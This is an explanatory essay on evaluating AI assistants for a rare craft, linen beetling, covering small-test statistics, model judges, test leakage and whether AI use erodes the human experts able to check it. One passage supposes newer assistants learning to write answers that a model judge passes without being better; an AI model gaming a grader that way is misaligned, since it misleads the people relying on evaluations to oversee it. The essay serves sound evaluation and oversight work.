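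The evaluator records in the notes the reason for each answer and which engine, starch and cloth it applies to, so that a later user can decide when to retire an item. If Sam says to check the left edge first because the door is on that side, and the mill later moves the engine, a volunteer can see from the notes that the answer no longer holds.

### Checking the two beetlers

Sam and Ann answer all 60 items alone before comparing notes. If they disagree on six, they discuss those six while the evaluator records the discussion. If they then settle four, the evaluator should also keep their original answers to those four, since one expert may just have given way. Each of the other two items can stay in the test if both answers would produce good cloth, but not if either would ruin it.

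A few weeks later, each beetler answers ten of the items again. Suppose two of the 20 answers change, or 10%. On a question with two options, an expert's two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip. If e is the chance of a slip, then 2e(1 − e) = 0.10, which makes e about 5%. An answer key that one beetler filled in once would be wrong on about three of the 60 items through carelessness alone, and a perfect assistant would lose those marks. Twenty repeats give only a rough figure, because the true share of changed answers could be anywhere from 3% to 30%. Having both beetlers answer every item catches most slips, because an error goes unnoticed only if both slip on the same item.

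The Oshiwambo plan includes further checks that suit a small panel. Native speakers will rate translations in random order for meaning and fluency, without knowing which system produced them. Each session will include five to ten calibration items, translations already known to be good or bad, so that Küpers can exclude raters who misjudge them. About 40 volunteers are available, so the project can do without a few.

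Sam and Ann are irreplaceable, but the evaluator could still use calibration items to detect when they are tired. The evaluator could spread ten pieces of cloth across their sessions, five that buyers kept and five that buyers returned. If Ann judges them all correctly in the mornings but misses two late one afternoon, she should repeat that afternoon's work. When Sam and Ann mark free-text answers, the evaluator should mix in some from a newcomer with a textbook and rewrite all the answers in the same plain style, so that they can't tell from the style which came from an assistant.

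### How much can 60 items show?

An assistant with a true error rate of 5% would still have about a 4.6% chance of getting all 60 items right (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). By the usual 95% standard, a perfect score therefore rules out only error rates above about 5%. Dividing three by the number of items gives a quick estimate of this limit. Ruling out an error rate above 1% would take about 300 items without a mistake, which is more than Sam and Ann could supply.

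Results for parts of the test are much less certain. The portion of the Oshiwambo test that produces the main score will have about nine items for each grammatical feature, and an assistant that gets all nine right could still have an error rate of 28%. Küpers therefore plans to use the results for each feature only to find weak spots. The calculation also assumes that the items are independent. If the evaluator wrote the 60 items about only 12 rolls, and an assistant tended to get all the items about a roll right or all of them wrong, an assistant with a perfect score could still have an error rate of up to 22%.

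Bootstrapping, a common way to estimate uncertainty, repeatedly draws new samples from the results and measures how much the score varies. When every result is correct, every new sample is perfect too, so the method misleadingly reports no uncertainty. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that most bootstrap ranges were too narrow for tests with fewer than 100 items. For right-or-wrong items, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, a formula that also works near 0% and 100%. If an assistant makes three mistakes in 60, its observed error rate is 5% and the Wilson interval is about 2% to 14%.

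Sixty items are also too few to separate similar assistants. Suppose one gets 53 right and another gets 47, and they differ on ten items, with the first right on eight and the second on two. Two equally good assistants would split ten items at least that unevenly about one time in nine. In Arawjo's experiment with eight versions of a prompt, picking the version that scored highest on 20 items was wrong 43% of the time. Arnal and colleagues needed about 100 problems to reliably separate each of their six models from the next.

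### Keeping the test private

Like the entries in a mill ledger, these items cannot be replaced, so all but a few samples should stay offline. By contrast, Küpers will publish all 600 Oshiwambo sentences, including a "blind" set of 180 that developers are not supposed to look at while building their systems. This keeps honest developers from accidentally tuning their systems to the test, though Küpers expects that published translations will eventually end up in some model's training data. When that happens, Oshiwambo speakers can write more sentences.

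Even unpublished items can leak. When an evaluator tests an assistant through a company's website, the company receives the questions. The evaluator can avoid this with downloadable models by running them on a computer that isn't connected to the internet. For other models, the evaluator could use 40 items regularly and seal the remaining 20 until there is reason to suspect a leak. Splitting the items makes each test less precise, because a perfect score on 40 items rules out only error rates above about 7%, and a perfect score on 20 rules out only those above about 14%.

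### Checklists for longer answers

Experts can write a checklist of points that a good answer should contain, and somebody else can apply it. This tests whether an assistant gives good advice in its own words, which fixed-answer items can't show. In the EuroExec study, two experts grading the same answer agreed better when they used a checklist of five to ten points than when they gave general ratings from 1 to 5 (a correlation of 0.52 versus 0.29).

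Checklists take a lot of expert time. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) report in *EXPERTLONGBENCH* that experts spent over ten hours on one for summarising legal cases. At that rate, writing four would take all of Sam and Ann's time. But Ruan and colleagues used that checklist for 100 cases, while Arnal and colleagues wrote a new one for each problem. *Xpertbench* (2026) also has a separate checklist for each task, with 15 to 40 weighted points. The beetlers would do better to write one checklist for faults on a running roll and use it for many questions.

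The points need to state the correct advice, not just name a topic. Models in Ruan and colleagues' test addressed over 67% of the required topics, but the best model scored only 26.8% once accuracy counted. An assistant that recommends spraying would earn credit for "Explains how to treat a dry edge" but not for "Says to rewind the cloth before creases form." The list should also include mistakes that fail the whole answer. Otherwise, an answer could cover all eight points, add one ruinous instruction and still get full marks.

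A checklist shouldn't be tested only on answers from the experts who wrote it. Expert-written answers to 33 of the EuroExec problems passed 92.4% of the time, while the best model passed 56.9% of all 413 problems. But the experts who wrote those answers had also written the checklists, so it isn't surprising that they covered nearly every point. The blind rankings are better evidence. In those, graders preferred the expert's answer to all six models' answers 74% of the time. The evaluator can avoid the problem by having Ann write some answers and marking them against a checklist that only Sam has worked on.

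*FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared how three model judges and three financial analysts applied such a list, using 4,052 checklist items about financial reports. Models and analysts agreed on 84.8% of items, slightly more than the 81.1% on which the analysts agreed with each other. When the three models disagreed on an item, the analysts also disagreed 60% of the time, so disagreement among models is a useful sign that an item is unclear.

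Model judges agree less with people when the criteria are more subjective. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five model judges with three people on questions about culture. On the quality of the answer, the models agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with each other. On two criteria that were more subjective, the figures were 58% and 66%. A model should therefore find it easier to judge whether an answer mentions rewinding than whether it shows good sense.

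Rewording the checklist later until several models agree would be a mistake. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying criteria without human marks made model judges agree more with one another but not with people.

### Making 60 expert marks go further

Sam and Ann can mark only 80 free-text answers in the eight hours set aside for this. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that can give a more precise average score from those few marks. A model judge marks many answers, and the experts mark a small random sample of them. The evaluator measures the average difference between the judge's marks and the experts' marks on the sample, then corrects the judge's overall average by that amount.

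Suppose an assistant has answered 2,000 learners' questions and the judge passes 80% of the answers. Sam and Ann mark 60 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge passed 48 of the 60, but they pass only 42, because six answers that it passed are wrong. It never failed an answer that they pass. The judge's average is therefore ten percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate of the assistant's accuracy is 70%. The 95% margin of error is

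1.96 × √(d²/n + j²/N)

Here d is the standard deviation of the expert's mark minus the judge's, n is the number of answers the experts marked, j is the standard deviation of the judge's marks, and N is the number of answers the judge marked. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, d is 0.30 and j is 0.40, and the formula gives a margin of about eight percentage points. With only the 60 expert marks, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/60), or about 12 points. Sam and Ann would have to mark about 130 answers to reduce it to eight without the judge.

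There may never be 2,000 different questions to ask about a craft as small as beetling, and rewording the same ones doesn't help. But even with 200, the margin of error would be a little over nine points, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having so few expert marks.

The method works only if the 60 answers are a random sample of the ones the judge marked. If Sam and Ann chose the most interesting ones, the judge's errors on those might not be typical. The evaluator uses the other 20 marked answers to improve the judge's instructions, because using the 60 would make the judge look more accurate on them than on the rest.

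Arawjo recommends 30 or more expert marks for each assistant, with a minimum of 15. The minimum seems sensible because the margins are less dependable with few marks. When *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) had correct answers for only 5% of the questions, the method's ranges contained the true value about 89% of the time on two benchmarks and 95% on a third.

The correction is still needed when the judge and the experts agree closely. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". A judge can match experts closely and still consistently favour one assistant. In one constructed example, the judge gave long answers higher marks and found no difference between a wordy assistant and a plainer one. Fifteen expert marks for each assistant were enough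 to show that the plainer one was better by 1.4 points out of 25.

The benefit depends on the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the experts', which is about 0.58 in the beetling example. At 0.4, Arawjo's formula makes 60 expert marks worth about 98. At 0.2, they are worth only 74, and Arawjo advises against using a judge below that level. The model judge in the Igbo test agreed so poorly with the linguist on cultural accuracy that it would almost certainly have failed this check. The evaluator should use the first 20 marked answers to check whether the judge is good enough to use. If it isn't, Sam and Ann can spend the remaining time on more fixed-answer items.

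Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the assistant it marks, no correction of this kind can more than double the value of expert marks. The invented judge slightly exceeds that limit only because it marks 90% of the answers correctly, while the assistant gets 70% right. The benefit will usually be smaller with a newer, better assistant.

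### When nobody can correct the judge

The ten-point correction applies only to one judge marking one assistant. Suppose a new assistant comes out after Sam and Ann have gone, and its answers are longer, better organised and wrong in different ways. The old judge can still mark them, but nobody can tell whether its marks are too high or too low, or by how much.

The EuroExec results show how much the error can vary, even for models available at the same time. The experts and a model judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, both marked all six models' answers against the checklists.

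| Model | Points met, according to experts | Points met, according to the judge | Judge's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 61.9% | 61.0% | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4% | 51.1% | −7.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 51.5% | 47.1% | −4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.5% | 39.9% | −7.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.9% | 34.5% | −8.4 |
| Mistral Large | 37.8% | 27.2% | −10.6 |

The judge ranked the models correctly. But if an evaluator had measured the judge's error on Mistral Large and applied the same correction to Fable 5, Fable 5's score would have been 71.6%, almost ten points too high.

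A judge can even rank new assistants in the wrong order when they know more than it does, just as a flawed answer key can favour the worse assistant. Dorner and colleagues proved that on two-option questions the judge reverses the ranking completely if every assistant is right wherever the judge is right. The judge then disagrees with an assistant only where the assistant is right and the judge is wrong, so the best assistant disagrees with the judge most often and gets the lowest score.

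Some developers train models specifically to judge answers, but these judges also go out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on older models' answers to mathematics problems and had them mark answers from newer, stronger models. The judges were less accurate on the newer answers in every case. Training them on newer answers raised accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points, but this was possible because the problems had known solutions. For free-text advice on beetling, someone would first have to mark the new answers.

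Judges may also be least reliable when grading the best assistants. In *Autorubric* (2026), two model judges applied the same criteria to reports from three systems. Their agreement was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the strongest, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The evaluator can keep the judge model from changing by using one that people can download and saving a copy with its exact instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that when the judge model changes, scores for single answers are likely to shift more than side-by-side comparisons of two answers. Even with a saved judge, the answers it has to mark will still change.

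It would be more useful for Sam and Ann to spend all 60 marks on one assistant than to divide them among four with different styles to see how much the correction varies. With 15 marks per assistant, each estimate would have a margin of error of about 15 points, too wide to reveal differences like those in the EuroExec table. Saving the marked answers would also let others try a new judge on them later.

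The fixed-answer items don't have this problem, because a volunteer with the key can mark a new assistant exactly as Ann would have. They can also help reveal problems with the judge. Suppose the judge's pass rate rises from 80% to 95% over several years while scores on the sealed fixed-answer items stay at 70%. The newer assistants may have become better at explaining things, or they may only have learned to write answers that the judge passes. With no expert left to mark a fresh sample, the evaluator should rely more on the fixed-answer score.

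## Does the use of AI reduce the number of people able to check it?

Sam and Ann stop marking answers because they retire. In other fields, AI itself might reduce the number of people who can check its advice. Practitioners might lose a skill because software does part of their work, learners might finish tasks without acquiring it, and fewer people might enter the field.

An invented example shows how the effects would differ. Suppose 100 people enter a profession each year, 40 of them become verifiers, able to check other people's work, and each keeps that ability for 30 years. The profession will have about 1,200 verifiers. If disuse shortens the 30 years to 25, the number falls to 1,000. If only 30 entrants a year become verifiers, it falls to 900. If 12% fewer people enter, it eventually falls to about 1,060, but it is only 24 lower five years after the smaller classes start to qualify,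 so the decline would be hard to notice for a long time.

### Do experts lose skill when AI helps them?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

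Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, worked in both periods. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a margin of error for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

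Critics doubt that AI caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also questions whether such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. That could have changed the kind of patient they saw as well as the workload.

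Some of the study's other figures are also reasons for caution. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before the software was introduced. The gap could be due to chance, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the later rates both with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation, that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups had got worse. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

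*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) reports a Norwegian trial of what happens when doctors stop using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
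|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. But for the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with any change between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so a fairly large loss could have gone unnoticed. The inexperienced doctors gained practice over the two years, which could have hidden a loss.

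The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish doctors had become less watchful but could still do the job, and the number of people able to check the AI would not have fallen. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses, found no decline over three years in examinations without AI. The study covered only one centre, and its team included developers of the software.

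Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, which isn't harmful in itself. Their letter has the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In their published reply, the Polish researchers call their study "hypothesis-generating". The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study, so the case that experts lose skill through using AI currently depends on one disputed result.

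### Do learners still acquire the skill?

The evidence about learners is stronger because researchers can assign them to use AI or not. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn Trio, a library of ready-made code that lets a program do several things at once. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone was told to complete two tasks as fast as possible, within 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

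The programmers who used the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who didn't averaged 67%, according to *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that hosted the research. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a verifier needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

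The programmers' scores seem to have depended heavily on how they used the assistant. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the programmers by how they used AI. Twelve relied on it to write or repair their code, and they averaged about 33%. The other twelve asked it for explanations or asked it only conceptual questions, and they averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the people without AI. But the programmers chose how to use it, so the second group may have been better or keener learners to begin with.

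Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how working programmers pick up a new tool than of how beginners become experts. Participants also took the quiz straight after the tasks, so we don't know whether the gap would have lasted.

Other trials have produced conflicting results on whether AI helps or harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised their later scores on a test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, so the average person with access would have outscored about 61% of those without. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who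 had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. In another set of trials, with 1,222 people, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

These results are consistent with each other if explanations help and ready-made answers don't, though in each case the learners again chose what to ask. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning some people an assistant that gives only hints and explanations, and others one that gives only solutions.

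A learner at a beetling machine has to do the physical work themselves, so they will run into errors whatever the assistant does, but they can still leave the decisions to the assistant. Writing down what they would do before asking it might help, and would be easy to try. Model-written guidance can also help novices, as it did in the tutoring experiment.

But someone who learns from an assistant may also learn its mistakes. If it wrongly teaches them that a fine spray cures a drying edge, they will later mark that advice as correct. They would count as a new beetler in a survey of the craft, but their judgment on this question would only repeat the assistant's. A trainee therefore needs to learn some of the craft from another source, such as an experienced beetler or a spoiled roll, before they can check the assistant.

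### Are fewer people entering expert fields?

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, autumn 2026) reports a survey of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, with 268 responses from almost 60 institutions. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), nearly 70% of respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and over three-quarters said the speed of AI progress was draining their motivation.

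The three researchers, themselves graduate students at MIT, originally planned a small questionnaire for their own department so that they could write to the department about the problems AI was causing. The questionnaire then spread to other universities, and worried people were probably more likely to answer it and pass it on. About 188 people reported a fall. If the questionnaire reached 1,000 people, the true share among them could be anywhere from 19%, if nobody who ignored it would have reported a fall, to 92%, if all of them would have.

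The survey question, partly reproduced in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026), was about the probability of continuing in academic mathematics. A drop from 90% to 85% therefore counts towards the 70% just as much as a drop from 90% to 10%. The survey can't show how many people will leave, or how many would have left anyway because academic jobs are scarce. Those who leave to work for a company may still be fully able to check a proof.

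Losing human checkers matters less in mathematics than in most fields, because a program can check a proof but not, for example, a roll of linen. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of computer code. A program checked every line, although DeepTech reported that people had yet to understand the argument.

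Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Total enrolment in American higher education rose by 0.2%, according to National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). The centre bases these early figures on a panel of institutions and will revise them in January.

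Since other subjects held steady, something about computing probably put students off. Fear that AI will take entry-level programming jobs is a plausible reason, but enrollment counts don't show why students chose another subject. The decline had begun by autumn 2025, when the National Student Clearinghouse found falls of 3.6% to 14.0%, depending on the type of institution and degree. Some students may have chosen similar degrees under other names, since data science and data analytics were growing quickly and had nearly 80,000 students by then. Data scientists may be able to check much of the same code.

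Graduate programmes also face other problems. The number of international graduate students in the United States fell 4.3% between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions new limits on federal loans and the cost of study alongside uncertainty about AI. To separate these causes, researchers could compare applicants who had seen different forecasts of programming jobs, or ask the same students about their plans before and after a major AI release.

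AI can't be the main reason most endangered crafts are declining, because the decline began long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The first Red List came out five years earlier. The usual causes are a shrinking market, low earnings and the cost of training somebody for years. An assistant might slightly worsen the decline if an owner used it as an excuse not to take on an apprentice, as Campbell Soup reportedly did with its expert system in the 1980s. It might equally help a learner who has no teacher.

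### Paying people to learn

The most direct way to get a new verifier is to pay someone to train as one. If an apprentice costs an employer £20,000 a year in wages and the master's lost time, a five-year apprenticeship like Ron MacDonald's costs £100,000. A £4,000 grant would pay for tools or a short course, but would cover about ten weeks of the apprenticeship.

The evidence on whether training works comes from a few individual cases. Steve Overthrow's progress in making sieves under Mike Turnock suggests that a little help can be enough when the craft is fairly simple and the learner is determined. David Adrian Smith's courses in making glass signs had not produced a successor by 2019, which suggests that harder crafts need more help. Short courses may still produce people who can usefully judge the work.

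Training also fails if there is no work afterwards. A grant could pay a young person to learn beetling from Smyth, but it wouldn't make Savile Row buy more linen. A funder who cared more about having someone who could check AI than about supporting a business could pay the trainee to beetle a few rolls a year and keep them as samples. At 140 hours a roll and ten hours a day, two rolls would take 28 days.

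Since the 1950s, Japan's government has designated individual masters of important crafts and performing arts, commonly known as living national treasures. It pays each of them about two million yen a year (roughly £10,000) towards practising their skill and training successors. That isn't enough to live on, but the title also brings prestige and customers.

It is hard to tell how many skills the scheme has saved, because the government chooses people who are already outstanding, and their crafts might have found successors without the scheme. A fair comparison would need similar crafts whose masters just missed being chosen. The scheme could also leave a craft with a single line of teaching, and then all the successors might share one master's mistakes.

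### Keeping up the practice

Builders have replaced the main wooden buildings of the Ise shrine in Japan about every 20 years since 690, most recently in 2013. A carpenter who helps at 20 can take charge of part of the work at 40 and advise at 60. If the interval were 50 years, that carpenter would be 70 at the next rebuilding, and nobody who had led the last one would still be working.

Carpenters put up the new buildings on an empty plot beside the old ones, so they can compare their work with a finished example before the old buildings come down. Preparations for the 2013 rebuilding began eight years earlier, so the work takes up a good part of each cycle. At the Barrow shipyard, by contrast, a gap of about ten years caused serious trouble.

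The Ise shrine does not prove that regular practice preserves everything. Civil wars interrupted the rebuilding for more than 120 years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. The builders who resumed it must have relied on records and on carpenters who had worked on other buildings, which suggests that a craft can survive a long gap if related work continues. But no one alive when it resumed had taken part in an earlier rebuilding, so nobody could have noticed if some technique had changed. There is also no second shrine without the 20-year rebuilding rule to compare it with.

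American weapons designers lost their equivalent of a rebuilding when testing stopped. A mill could arrange one cheaply by running the engine once a year, with a learner making the decisions and a retired beetler watching.

### Scheduled work without AI

Where experts already use AI, employers could set aside time for them to work without it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the software off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) similarly proposes that mathematics departments rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when they train and hire people. Neither proposal comes with evidence that it works.

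The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that working without AI part of the time preserves skill. After the software arrived, the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations, or 47%, without it. If their skill did decline, working without AI almost half the time did not prevent it. They might have needed feedback on what they missed, which an ordinary examination doesn't provide.

Practice without AI can have a downside too. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in about eight more examinations per hundred with the software, so switching it off for training could leave some patients' polyps unnoticed. Simulated cases avoid this, and they also provide the missing feedback because somebody knows where the polyps are.

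An employer would have to make sure that people switched the AI off. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers solved the problem only by moving to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings.

Keeping separate records is sensible, but it would rarely reveal that a particular person was losing skill. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 820 examinations before and 820 after, by the formula for comparing two groups. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each before the software arrived. A test on prepared cases needs far fewer, because every case can contain something to find. A mill could give its beetlers the same box of linen each year, with the labels covered and no AI assistant, and see whether they still pick out the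 pieces that buyers sent back.
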